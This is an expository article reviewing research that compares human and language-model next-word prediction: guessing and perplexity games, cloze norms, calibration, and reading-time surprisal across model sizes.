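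So the researchers paid in points for something other than the best guess. If a player gives A a probability of $p$, the score is $g(A)\log p$ when A turns out to be real and $g(B)\log(1-p)$ when B does. The player's expected score is then proportional to

$$h(A)\,g(B)\cdot g(A)\log p\;+\;h(B)\,g(A)\cdot g(B)\log(1-p)$$

Both terms contain the factor $g(A)\,g(B)$, so it has no effect on which answer is best. What remains is largest when

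$$p=\frac{h(A)}{h(A)+h(B)}$$

which is 80% in the example. A player who wants points should therefore report the ratio of their own probabilities, whatever they believe about GPT-2-small. The displayed score had a constant added so that an answer of 50% always earned zero.

This works if players maximise expected points, which the researchers call "a questionable assumption". The instructions were to skip the theory and play as if the rival had been picked at random from all other tokens. Even so, some players found the scoring hard to understand. One reader reported losing 400 points on an answer of 30%, and learned from a reply that the penalty is large when GPT-2-small gives the true token a high probability. Anyone who responded by hedging towards 50% would have looked like a worse predictor than they were.

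### Human perplexity came out high, for more than one reason

The researchers used the same procedure and questions to test GPT-2-medium and a two-layer model with 14 million parameters that they had trained themselves. GPT-2-small's score is perfect by construction, because the method measures distance from that model.

People had higher perplexity than the models. Shlegeris and colleagues show the human estimate only as a bar on a chart and say they have no good way to measure human perplexity precisely. The 2022 post called the estimate inconsistent with Shannon's bounds and suggested that the setup might have inflated it. A reader, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that the estimate fits the higher estimates from Cover and King's betting experiment.

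A known sampling error makes people's loss look lower than it is, because about ten draws per prompt often miss a token that matters. Suppose a reader gives 80% to a wrong token and 10% to the true one, while GPT-2-small gives that wrong token only 1%. The full sum of ratios is 10, and the wrong token accounts for 8 of it. Ten draws will miss this token about 90% of the time. The sum is then about 2, as if the reader had given the true token 50%, and the estimated loss is about 1 bit instead of 3.3.

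The researchers measured this error on models whose true loss they could calculate. With about 40 draws per prompt, the estimate was at most 0.5 bits too low, even for a model whose true loss differed from GPT-2-small's by 1.3 bits. The error could be larger for the human data, which had fewer draws. But this error makes any predictor look better than it is, especially those that differ most from GPT-2-small, so it can't explain why people did worse.

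Poor calibration, which was Mahoney's objection to the betting game, could explain much of it. Every unlikely token adds to the sum of ratios, so the sum depends heavily on how close to zero a reader is willing to set each ratio. Even when a reader is practically sure of the true token, 50 conceivable rivals would each add to the sum.

| Answer for the true token against each rival | Ratio per rival | Sum of ratios | Implied probability | Loss |
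|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1/99 | 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.6 bits |
| 90% | 1/9 | 6.6 | 0.15 | 2.7 bits |

The reader who says 90% appears to have a perplexity more than four times as high on this token, even though the two readers may know exactly the same things about the text. Players also cannot go above 99%, even when the alternative is obviously absurd. When the researchers rounded all answers to a few values, the models' estimated perplexity rose sharply but the human estimate barely moved, which suggests that players made little use of the finer options they had.

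Comments under the post support this. One reader scored 747 points on the 40-question set, against 755 for GPT-2-small and −55 for the two-layer model, and said that the hard part was deciding how confident to be. Another scored 175, while the two-layer model got 921. Both readers were self-selected, but the gap between their scores suggests that the game measures more than knowledge of English.

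The human estimate stayed above the models' when the researchers repeatedly discarded a random half of the players, so a few bad players did not cause the gap. It also stayed higher when they kept only the 84 of the 120 questions whose true token was a whole word.

The perplexity experiment supports the claim that people are bad at giving numerical probabilities for tokens. The guessing game, in which people don't give probabilities, is much stronger evidence that they are bad at predicting tokens.

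### Experts, brains and writers

People call AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, superhuman by comparing it with professionals who trained for years and outperformed many competitors. One reader objected that nobody has practised next-token prediction like that. A reply in the discussion guessed that the best possible human players would still lose to GPT-3, but was unsure about GPT-2. The revised paper takes a similar position: some people might beat models the size of GPT-2-small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but it is very unlikely that even the best could beat substantially larger ones. No one has tested this, but it seems reasonable, given that GPT-3 was right almost twice as often as the average player and that seven people showed no benefit from five hours of play.

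Another reader objected that the game doesn't test human prediction at all. On this view, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, including language, but a player can't consult those predictions directly. The player has to read, deliberate and pick an answer on a screen, with almost no training. A language model that had to play by using a robot to read a monitor and enter answers would fail too. The reader also argued that people's skill at reading, writing and mathematics is better evidence of how well the brain predicts text.

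Replies disputed both points. They argued that the complaint about the interface would apply to any contest between people and machines, including AlphaGo's matches, and that people may be good at mathematics for reasons unrelated to predicting text. One commenter suggested that much of a model's advantage could come from fine details of wording that don't affect anyone's life, so there would have been no reason for any part of the brain to learn them. The guessing game cannot settle whether the brain learns such details, because it records only what people can report. Reading times are better suited to the question because they vary with predictability and don't require anyone to guess.

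Barnett objected to what was being counted as language modelling. He argued that companies build models to write, so the fair test is whether a judge can tell a long generated text from a human one. He reasoned that an article by a person has, almost by definition, a fairly high probability under the true distribution of human text. A long article by a 2022 model would have a probability close to zero, because it would contain some incoherence that no person would produce.

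The reply was that the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model that beats people at predicting each token also beats them at predicting whole texts. If the standard is whatever people write, no machine could exceed it.

The two sides were measuring different things. Log loss measures how much probability the model assigns to text that people wrote, while Barnett's test measures how probable the model's own text would be coming from people. A predictor can do very well on one and terribly on the other. Suppose a model is perfect except for a 1% chance, at every token, of writing something no person would. Its log loss is only 0.015 bits per token above the minimum, so it would be nearly unbeatable in the guessing game. But its chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so it couldn't write a decent essay.

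A competent writer can still be poor at predicting text, because writing well takes only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well means allowing for all of them. Shlegeris and colleagues give this as the reason their result surprises people. Their experiments leave open whether people or models write better, but they do show that writing better than GPT-2 is no evidence that a person also predicts better.

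### What the revision changed

Journal reviewers asked for several of the checks described above, including the whole-word filter and the test for memorised pages. Roger later added a comment to the 2022 post saying that the original results "were slightly overstated". He now considers unfamiliar tokens "a big reason" for people's low accuracy, and says their trouble with fine-grained probabilities may be a reason for their high perplexity. His sentence about GPT-2-small contains a stray negative, but in context he must mean that he no longer thinks this model is clearly better than people. He remains confident that people do much worse than the smallest base models used in practice to generate text, such as StableLM-1.6B.

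The revised paper is not quite consistent on this point. Its abstract says that GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large outperform people, while its discussion still says that people are worse than GPT-2-small. The abstract's claim is safer because it relies only on the guessing game and leaves some room for the handicap of unfamiliar tokens.

All of these models are very old. No one seems to have repeated either experiment with a current model, and there is little reason to do so just to check the ranking, since newer base models predict text even better. Researchers now study how human and model predictions differ. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) starts from the models' advantage over people and treats it as a problem for psychologists who use models to stand in for readers.

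Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) collected people's next-word guesses on five texts made by repeating passages. People's predictions and GPT-2's were closely aligned the first time a passage appeared, but quickly diverged when it appeared again. The researchers traced the divergence to a few attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of its context. Giving those heads a bias towards recent text made the model behave much more like people, which suggests that the original model used distant text more than human memory allows. Web pages also repeat names and phrases, so better recall may explain part of the models' lead in the guessing game.

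### Examining a model that predicts better than its examiner

Redwood became interested in the question through interpretability, research that examines a network's internal states to work out what it is computing. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that researchers should expect a language model to have more information about a text than they do. They connect this with interpretability researcher Chris Olah's conjecture that networks get easier to understand as they approach human ability, because they arrive at concepts people also use, and then get harder as they move beyond it. If small models already exceed human ability at the one task they are trained on, some of what they have learned may not correspond to any human concept.

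The experiments support the first part of this claim better than the second. A model that is right 56% of the time where people are right 29% of the time must be using regularities that the players missed or couldn't apply, but the scores don't show what those regularities are. The researchers say that next-token prediction is largely a matter of guessing sentence structure and word choice, and a fine sense of which synonym is more common is not really an alien concept. The human examiner may also know more than the model about many particular passages, even though the model's average score is higher.

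Language models' lead over people at predicting web text makes it harder to tell whether a model is guessing. A sentence that seems to a person to have many plausible continuations may contain clues that the model can use to narrow them down.

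## What people write in the blank, compared with model probabilities

In a cloze task, psychologists show a large group of people the beginning of a sentence and ask each person for the next word, to find out how many ways the sentence seems to continue. Wilson Taylor introduced the task in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. People's answers form a distribution over words, which researchers can compare directly with a model's next-token distribution.

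### From a hundred answers to a distribution

Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020) reported the largest English collection in *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*. They wrote 3,085 sentences of eight to ten words, removed the last word of each, and recruited 309 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to supply it. They asked participants for "the first word that comes to mind, not the most interesting response". At least 100 people completed each sentence. The researchers corrected typing errors by hand and calculated each word's cloze probability, which is the share of people who gave that word.

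For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___", 43% of people wrote "hive", 19% "swarm" and 9% "bee", with the rest spread over "nest", "wasp" and six other words, giving an entropy of 2.66 bits. For "The baby's face puckered when she ate something ___", 94% wrote "sour", and the entropy is only 0.48 bits. Agreement varies even more across the German sentences in the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*. All 201 people who completed a sentence about a streetlamp wrote "Licht" (light), while 5% gave the most common answer to the most open sentence.

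These figures depend a little on how the researchers count answers. For example, Peelle and colleagues treat "hive" and "beehive" as different words, and merging them would raise the most common answer's share from 43% to 47%.

### Larger models come closer to people

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares people's answers for all 3,085 sentences with the predictions of seven base models from the Pythia family. The models range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and were all trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. For each word that people wrote, the paper uses the probability that the model gave to the word's first token. About half of the answers were common words that consist of a single token. For the others, this method can overstate the probability that the model gives to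 the word. If "carpet" begins with the token "car", for example, that token is always at least as probable as the whole word.

Larger models generally matched people better. The best model was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents. Its probabilities had a correlation of 0.49 with the human shares, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. On average, words that 75% of people chose got a probability of only about 25%. The model did reasonably well on words that nearly everyone or almost nobody wrote, but gave too little probability to those in between.

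An earlier study of the same sentences, *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024), gave a more pessimistic result. Pythia-160M's first choice matched people's most popular answer only 28% of the time. But a person would not score 100% on this test either. In the Munich database, a randomly chosen German participant would give the most popular answer 46% of the time on average.

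The bees sentence shows how the errors change with size.

| Rank | People | Pythia-70M | Pythia-2.8B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hive (43%) | lot | swarm | bee |
| 2 | swarm (19%) | swarm | bee | swarm |
| 3 | bee (9%) | bee | h | hive |
| 4 | nest (8%) | new | was | black |
| 5 | wasp (6%) | threat | colony | bad |

Pythia-70M gives the highest probability to "lot", which often follows "a" but has nothing to do with bees. The larger Pythia's list is almost entirely about bees, if "h" and "was" are the first pieces of "hive" and "wasp", as Jacobs and Grobol suggest. It still gives "swarm" a higher probability than "hive", the more common human answer.

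To measure how much the models relied on short phrases, Jacobs and Grobol built a 5-gram model from Wikipedia. This model scores a token by how often that token followed the previous four. If that sequence never occurred, the model drops the earliest of the four tokens, repeats the calculation and multiplies the score by 0.4. In the example, "bees" is five words before the blank, so it is outside the context the 5-gram model uses. The correlation between Pythia's predictions and the 5-gram scores was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the largest. For human answers, it was 0.18.

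This fits the idea that small models rely on familiar phrases while larger ones make more use of the whole sentence. The evidence is indirect, though, because a model could rely on short phrases and still differ from counts taken from Wikipedia. There is weaker evidence that larger models also better capture the meanings of people's answers. Jacobs and Grobol compared which words had similar meanings among the models' answers and among people's. For each word, they listed its 20 nearest neighbours in each set, and the average overlap between the two lists rose only from 48.7% for Pythia-70M to 49.8% for Pythia-2.8B. With shorter lists, model size made no significant difference.

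The gap between people and models doesn't seem to arise in a model's last layers. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, examined Pythia-160M, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which is trained to fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's hidden state into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. If the models first formed human-like predictions and then made them less so in later layers, an intermediate layer should match people better than the output does. In all three models the final layer matched best, with a rank correlation of at most 0.45.

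Pythia's probabilities for the human answers rose gradually from layer to layer, while those of GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed sharply at the last layer. However, the logit lens may miss information in the early layers because it decodes them as if they represented words in the same form as the last layer. It mostly produces strings of brackets when applied to an early layer of Pythia.

The final predictions of Pythia and GPT-2 correlated at 0.92 with each other, about twice as high as Pythia's correlation with people. Their predictions therefore differ from human answers in much the same way, even though the two models have different training data and internal computations. The cause may be something they share, such as the goal of predicting text.

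### Why a calibrated model can miss the human shares

Jacobs and Grobol write that a model giving 25% probability to words that 75% of people chose "seems to be a case of miscalibration". Their comparison can't establish this, because to check calibration, one collects the words to which the model gave some probability, such as 25%, and counts how often they came next. They instead collected the words that 75% of people chose and looked up the model's probabilities.

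The difference matters whenever the model lacks information. A predictor that gives 25% to every option in a four-option quiz is perfectly calibrated, because its underestimates for the correct answers are balanced by its overestimates for the wrong ones. Likewise, a small model that can't determine which of several words fits a sentence will give too little probability to the popular word and too much to the others. The shortfall shows how much information the model lacks, and it would appear even if the model were calibrated and people's answers perfectly matched the frequencies in text.

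People's answers also differ considerably from how often each continuation appears in text. In *Cloze but no cigar*, Smith and Levy (2011) chose 300 four-word sentence beginnings that were common enough in a trillion words of web text for them to count what came next. They then asked 134 students to continue the same beginnings.

| Sentence beginning | Next word | Share in web text | Share of people |
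|---|---|---|---|
| He played a key | role | 94% | 42% |
| After a cup of | tea | 39% | 61% |
| After a cup of | coffee | 40% | 28% |
| In the winter and | spring | 66% | 40% |
| In the winter and | summer | 4% | 32% |
| It usually takes the | form | 34% | 1.5% |

A model that matched web text perfectly would give "role" a probability of 94%, more than twice its cloze probability. Across all the sentence beginnings, the correlation between people's answers and text frequencies was 0.52 for the web and 0.59 for a large collection of books. Smith and Levy calculated these correlations on a logarithmic scale and used different sentences, so they are not directly comparable with Pythia's 0.49. But they suggest that even a perfect model of text would be far from perfect at predicting cloze answers.

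This is partly because each person has to reduce a set of expectations to one word. Suppose every reader thinks that "swarm" has a 40% chance of coming next and "hive" and "nest" 30% each. If readers pick words at random in these proportions, the cloze shares will match their expectations. If they all write the word they find most likely, "swarm" will get 100%, and a model that assigns it the same 40% probability as the readers will appear to underestimate "swarm" by 60 percentage points.

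Smith and Levy's data show that this explanation is incomplete. People's answers were more spread out than the continuations found in text, whereas they would have been more concentrated if people generally wrote the most common one. In the fitted model, cloze shares were proportional to text frequencies raised to the power of 0.79, which would turn a 90–10 split into 85–15. People also favoured words that were familiar, concrete or associated with a word in the sentence, which may be why "winter" led so many to write "summer" or "fall". On sentences like these, a good model of text should therefore usually give the top word a higher probability than the share of people who write it, but Pythia gave it a lower one.

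A difference in the task probably explains some of Pythia's shortfall. Peelle and colleagues asked for the last word of a sentence, while Pythia predicts the next token of a text that may continue. "He hated bees and feared encountering a new" could begin a longer sentence, but nobody would write "new" in the blank. The same applies to "lot", and to GPT-2's "black" and "bad".

Jacobs and Grobol partly corrected for this by ignoring every word that no participant wrote and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The model still gave most human answers too little probability, but it may have given slightly too much to the most popular ones. The shares of participants who gave each answer also add up to 1, so after rescaling, any shortfall on some answers must be balanced by an excess on others. The remaining mismatch is therefore in how the model divides probability among the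 human answers.

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, measured calibration separately from agreement with people. They used the Provo Corpus, which has 55 short passages with about 40 human guesses for nearly every word. The probability GPT-2 gave its top choice differed from how often that choice was the actual next word by an average of 2 percentage points. The same test on the share of people who gave the most common guess found a difference of 14 points. GPT-2 was thus very well calibrated to the text, and better calibrated than the human guesses.

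To compare GPT-2 with people, Ilia and Aziz used the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_w |p(w)-q(w)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common. The average distance between GPT-2 and people was 0.64. Two halves of the human group were 0.42 apart, partly because each half had only about 20 answers per blank. Ilia and Aziz conclude that the usual calibration measure is unreliable for this task and advise against using it. The measure does compare a model's confidence with the actual next word in the text, as intended, but it doesn't show whether the model would answer as a group of people would.

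A training experiment supports this distinction. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) trained GPT-2 further on most of the Provo passages and tested it on the others. Training on the original text left the distance between the model's predictions and people's answers about the same, at 0.61. Training on people's answers to the same passages reduced it to 0.55, while the distance between two halves of the human group was 0.44. GPT-2 therefore learned something from the human answers that it did not learn from the text. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, improved much more, from 0.81 to 0.50, but became worse at questions with a single correct answer.

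### Disagreement between people who are each certain

The spread of cloze answers is often taken to show how unsure a reader is. But each participant gives only one answer per sentence, so the spread comes from comparing different people. Suppose four readers complete each of these sentences, and each reader writes a different word:

| Sentence | Answers | Entropy of the four answers | Each reader's own entropy |
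|---|---|---|---|
| My first name is ___ | Anna, Ben, Carla, David | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The suit of the card she drew was ___ | hearts, clubs, spades, diamonds | 2 bits | 2 bits |

In the first case every reader is certain, so all of the entropy comes from disagreement between readers. In the second no reader has any idea, so all of it comes from uncertainty within each reader. The formula that separates these two sources of entropy for several models also applies to readers, but it requires each reader's own distribution, which a single answer doesn't reveal.

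Researchers usually get around this by assuming that everyone has the same distribution and that each answer is a random draw from it. Jacobs and colleagues call this assumption "strong but usually implicit". Shlegeris and colleagues made a similar one when they pooled their players' judgments. Ilia and Aziz note that they can't easily check the assumption. The 61% who completed "After a cup of" with "tea" and the 28% who wrote "coffee" might all have been torn between the two, or they might have thought of what they drink themselves. Asking the same people again later would help separate these explanations, although some would remember their first answer.

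The spread of answers across a population is a poor measure of what goes on in any one reader's head, but this matters less for judging a language model than it does in psychology. A model that knows nothing about the writer should spread its probability over many first names, even though every writer knows their own. The model's uncertainty is aleatoric, because no further knowledge of language would reduce it. The spread across a population can therefore be a sensible standard for a model that has to predict an unknown writer.

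### What a small sample leaves out

A model gives some probability to every token, but a word that no participant wrote gets a cloze probability of zero. If each person has a 1% chance of writing a word, there is a 67% chance that nobody in a group of 40 will write it, and a 37% chance that nobody in a group of 100 will. Sampling error matters much less for popular words. A share of 75% among 100 people has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is far too small to explain why Pythia gave such words a probability of 25%.

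In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) tested how much this low resolution matters. On four of six measures of reading time, GPT-2's probabilities predicted how long people spent on a word better than cloze probabilities did. For each context, Nair and Oh then sampled as many words from GPT-2 as there were human answers, usually between 40 and 90, and replaced the original probabilities with each word's share of the sample. GPT-2 lost its overall advantage, so at least some of the apparent weakness of cloze data comes from the small number of answers rather than from how well people predict.

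Differences other than low resolution also mattered. GPT-2's predictions of reading times got worse when Nair and Oh gave words with similar meanings, such as "couch" and "sofa", a shared probability, and when they removed rare words from its vocabulary. They recommend larger cloze studies but point out that some limitations would remain, because participants have unlimited time and must produce a word, while readers only have to recognise one.

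As in the letter-guessing game, small samples make a text look more predictable than it is. Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle (2026) reshuffled the answers collected by Peelle and colleagues and tracked the entropy as they added one answer at a time, in *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?* They counted an estimate as stable once each new answer changed the average entropy by less than 0.005 bits. Sentences with an entropy below 1 bit needed about 21 answers, those above 2.5 bits needed about 67, and 90% of all sentences were stable by 81 answers.

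An entropy estimate that is stable in this sense can still be too low. The shortfall is roughly $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers and $c$ is a constant, so each new answer reduces it by about $c/n^2$. The remaining shortfall is therefore about $n$ times the latest change. With 81 answers and a latest change of 0.005 bits, it is about 0.4 bits. An error of this size hardly matters when comparing the bees sentence with the baby sentence, but it could reverse the order of two sentences with similar entropies.

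### Judging how open a context is

Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues also compared the entropy of people's answers with that of GPT-4o, a post-trained OpenAI model, by collecting 100 completions of each sentence from the model. For "The mother was against swearing, calling it a ___", 86% of people wrote "sin", and the entropy of their answers was 1.03 bits. GPT-4o's most frequent word made up 23% of its answers, and the entropy was 4.07 bits. For "The elite country club was luxurious and ___", people's answers varied more than GPT-4o's. People's most frequent word, "expensive", made up 26% of their answers, and the entropy was 4.29 bits, while GPT-4o wrote "exclusive" 96% of the time.

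GPT-4o's entropies don't measure what it knows, because the researchers had raised the randomness of its output and asked it to imitate a varied group of people. Its entropy on the English sentences averaged 1.06 bits higher than people's with one prompt and 0.61 bits lower with another. A base model's next-token distribution doesn't depend on instructions like these, so it is a better comparison for cloze answers.

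The country club sentence is a good example of an open context for such a comparison. Anyone who reads it knows enough about country clubs to finish it, and unlike "Vänern is the largest lake in ___", it has no hidden fact that would settle the answer. The swearing sentence is a good example of a closed context. If a base model spreads its probability widely there, one should check whether it is predicting words like "new" that would make the sentence longer, before concluding that it has missed something.

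Cloze answers are therefore useful for identifying clearly open or clearly closed sentences, provided that the participants had the relevant knowledge. They are much less suitable as target probabilities. For example, "role" made up 42% of the cloze answers after "He played a key", but writers use it there 94% of the time, so a model of text should not be trained or graded to match the 42%.

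## Reading times and the knowledge readers lack

Readers slow down at words they did not expect, so psychologists can measure prediction without asking anyone to guess. They compare the time a person spends on each word with its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the word's probability:

$$S(w_t)=-\log_2 P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. The probabilities usually come from a language model, in which case surprisal is the model's loss on that word.

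Brothers and Kuperberg, whose data Nair and Oh reanalyse, isolated the effect of predictability by putting the same word in three contexts. In one set, the target word is "glasses", and the sentences begin with "Her vision is terrible and", "She looks very different when" or "Her mother was adamant that" and all end with "she has to wear glasses in class". In a separate cloze test, people supplied the target word about 91% of the time in sentences of the first kind, 20% in the second and 1% in the third. People read the target word and the two words after it faster when the target was more predictable. The target's length and rarity can't explain the difference, because the word is the same in all three contexts.

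*On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that reading time in ordinary text rises roughly linearly with surprisal. A fall in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 therefore slows readers about as much as a fall from 1/200 to 1/400. This makes reading times informative about words too unlikely for anyone to write in a cloze test. But long and rare words also take longer to read, so researchers have to account for length and frequency before they treat a slowly read word as unexpected.

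### Scoring a model against readers

Much of this research uses two collections of reading times. For the Natural Stories Corpus, 181 people read ten English stories in a self-paced reading task, pressing a key to reveal each word. The time between key presses is the reading time. For the Dundee Corpus, an eye tracker recorded ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. Researchers usually measure reading time in this corpus from when the eyes first land on a word until they move past it, including any time spent looking back at earlier words.

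To score a model, researchers first fit a regression that predicts reading times from simple properties such as a word's length and its position in the sentence. They then add the model's surprisal as a predictor and record the gain in log-likelihood, which measures how much more probable the added predictor makes the observed reading times. Because the regression estimates how many milliseconds to add per bit of surprisal, a model whose surprisals were all half as large would get the same score. The score therefore depends on whether surprisal is high at the words where readers slow down.

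### Better predictors stopped matching readers

In early studies, language models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match human reading times better. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* reports this pattern across more than two dozen models. From around 2022, studies of larger models found that the better predictors matched reading times worse. Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen describe this reversal in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, a 2026 journal article.

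*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 17 models from three families, the largest with 66 billion parameters. On both corpora, surprisal from the smallest model in each family fitted human reading times best, and the fit generally got worse as the models got larger.

The two trends are parts of one curve. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) tracked eight Pythia models as they trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. For most of the models, the fit to reading times rose until they had seen about 2 billion tokens and then fell. Size made no consistent difference at the peak, but by the end of training each model fitted worse than the next smaller one. Oh and Schuler also trained some much smaller models, and the fit of the smallest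 levelled off instead of falling. When they plotted fit against perplexity, models of different sizes lay along a single hump-shaped curve. The early studies had probably used models on its rising side.

### Facts and names

Oh and Linzen explain the falling fit partly by how much large models retain from their training data. They give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of ___". A reader who knows the answer will expect "Tupelo", but many readers have never learned it or have forgotten it. In another example, where the next word is the astronomer's surname "Carrington", Meta's Llama 3 gives high probabilities to the names of astronomers, including the right one. Oh and Linzen compare its predictions with the answers of 41 people to illustrate how much more factual knowledge the model has.

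They estimate that an English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Much of that text is factual, such as Wikipedia articles, and models sometimes memorise a passage after only a few exposures. The curve peaks at two billion tokens, which is already more than ten times the child's total, so the peak does not mark the point where a model has trained on as much text as a person has experienced.

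The best evidence that names matter comes from the errors in Oh and Schuler's regressions. They grouped words by grammatical category and other properties, then looked for the groups on which larger models did especially badly. Proper names were among the worst groups for all three model families on both corpora. The regressions underestimated how long people spent reading names, and the error grew with model size. Other nouns and adjectives showed a similar pattern.

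The regressions also overestimated reading times for some function words, such as "would" and "and". In an invented example of why one error leads to the other, readers slow down by 50 milliseconds at a name and 15 at "would", and the delay should be proportional to surprisal.

| Model | Surprisal of the name | Surprisal of "would" | Best-fitting delay per bit | Predicted delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
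| Small | 10 bits | 3 bits | 5 ms | 50 ms and 15 ms |
| Large | 4 bits | 3 bits | 9.8 ms | 39 ms and 29 ms |

The large model is much better at predicting the name but no better at predicting "would". The regression therefore needs more time per bit to fit the long delay at the name, which makes its predicted reading time for "would" too high.

These errors don't prove that readers were missing a fact, and nobody asked the readers of either corpus which facts they knew. Once "Elvis" has appeared in a text, most readers can predict "Presley" as well as a model can. Oh and Schuler cite evidence that people spend longer on a name than on a common noun like "singer" because the name brings associations to mind, so a reader could slow down even at a name they fully expected.

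### Text that has already appeared

The other advantage Oh and Linzen describe is short-term memory. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can draw on a record of every earlier word in its context, which may be tens of thousands of words long or more. This record does not fade with time, so if a character in a long novel returns after many chapters, a model can retrieve the name when a reader may have forgotten it.

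The clearest demonstration is the repeated-passage experiment in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya et al., 2023). The 100 participants read passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories, each shown two to four times in a row at 400 milliseconds per word. About every 13 words, the display stopped and participants had to type the next word, with the previous ten still on the screen. They knew that text would repeat and earned bonuses for good performance.

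People improved modestly with each repetition, while GPT-2 was almost perfect after seeing a passage once. For one passage shown three times, the word-by-word correlation between people's accuracy and GPT-2's fell from 0.87 the first time to 0.24 the second and 0.05 the third.

GPT-2 does this with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. If "and" followed "farmhouse" earlier in the text, these heads raise the probability of "and" when "farmhouse" appears again. Reading times suggest that people have no such exact record of the text. Oh and Linzen report that people rereading a text did not speed up as much as they would have if they had remembered it word for word.

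### What changing the models has shown

The poor fit on names and the effect of model size are correlational evidence. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides knowing more names. Other studies have changed a model's training or memory directly and checked whether its predictions became more humanlike.

The Pythia results are partly of this kind, since two stages of the same model differ only in the amount of training. But more training changes grammar, vocabulary and factual knowledge together. A more targeted study, which Oh and Linzen also cite, trained models on biology and physics textbooks. Some of this training improved the models' match with expert readers, but too much made it worse.

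The most direct test of short-term memory comes from Vaidya and colleagues, who gave GPT-2 a bias towards recent text. They tuned the bias to match people's answers on one text, and it also brought GPT-2's accuracy on repeated passages closer to people's in the other four. But it slightly weakened the match on the first showing of a passage.

Several groups have also improved the fit to reading times by giving a model only a few recent words or by weighting its attention towards them. But Thamma and Heilbron (2025) found that a human-like fading memory helped models learn language while making their predictions of reading times worse.

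None of these studies controlled what the readers knew or remembered. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence "observational and preliminary" for this reason. They propose recording reading times on sentences that state facts about real people and places, then asking each reader whether they knew the fact. For short-term memory, they suggest texts that require readers to recall a list or a character's name after varying amounts of intervening text.

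Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer a rival explanation for the curve in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. They argue that reading times mostly follow the statistics of single words and very short phrases. In their data, the probability of a word given only the one before it matched reading times better than probabilities based on longer phrases. They then measured how closely each model's surprisal followed these two-word statistics at different stages of training. Across three model families and two eye-tracking datasets, this closeness had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with how well the model matched first-pass reading time (the time from first landing on a word to first leaving it).

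Their argument also depends on how little time readers have to combine a word with the meaning of everything before it. In normal reading, the eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs at least 110 of those to prepare the movement.

Limiting a model's context makes it more like a table of short phrases, so those experiments support both explanations. The near-perfect correlations don't distinguish between them either, because a model early in training relies on short phrases and also knows few facts. Both explanations could be partly right, since readers may depend heavily on short phrases and also lack facts that large models have.

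### Why cloze answers give the opposite result

Larger Pythia models match cloze answers better but reading times worse. These results are compatible because a cloze answer is a word that someone chose with time to think, while a reading time shows how much effort a given word took, even one that no reader would have suggested.

The materials also differ. The short sentences in Jacobs and Grobol's cloze comparison mostly require everyday knowledge. They contain few obscure names and no passages from earlier pages, so a large model's extra memory is unlikely to make its predictions differ from people's. The model also captures the sentence's meaning better, which still helps it predict people's answers. Jacobs and Grobol likewise suggest that cloze answers depend more on meaning and longer context, while reading may depend more on local statistics or how words look.

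Brain recordings support this distinction. The N400 is an electrical response that peaks roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears and is smaller for expected words. *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) compares Pythia's surprisal with data from nine N400 studies and four reading-time datasets.

| Measure | What it records | Match with larger models |
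|---|---|---|
| Cloze answer | A word chosen without time pressure | Better |
| N400 | The brain's response as it processes a word's meaning | Better, after 2 billion training tokens |
| Reading time | Time spent on a word already on the page | Worse, after 2 billion training tokens |

Large models match the N400 better, even though they match reading times worse. If they were simply too knowledgeable to resemble people, both matches should have got worse, which suggests that the type of measurement matters. But N400 experiments typically use short sentences written for the purpose, so a model's factual knowledge may also have little effect on its predictions.

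### Human difficulty is a poor label for a model's ignorance

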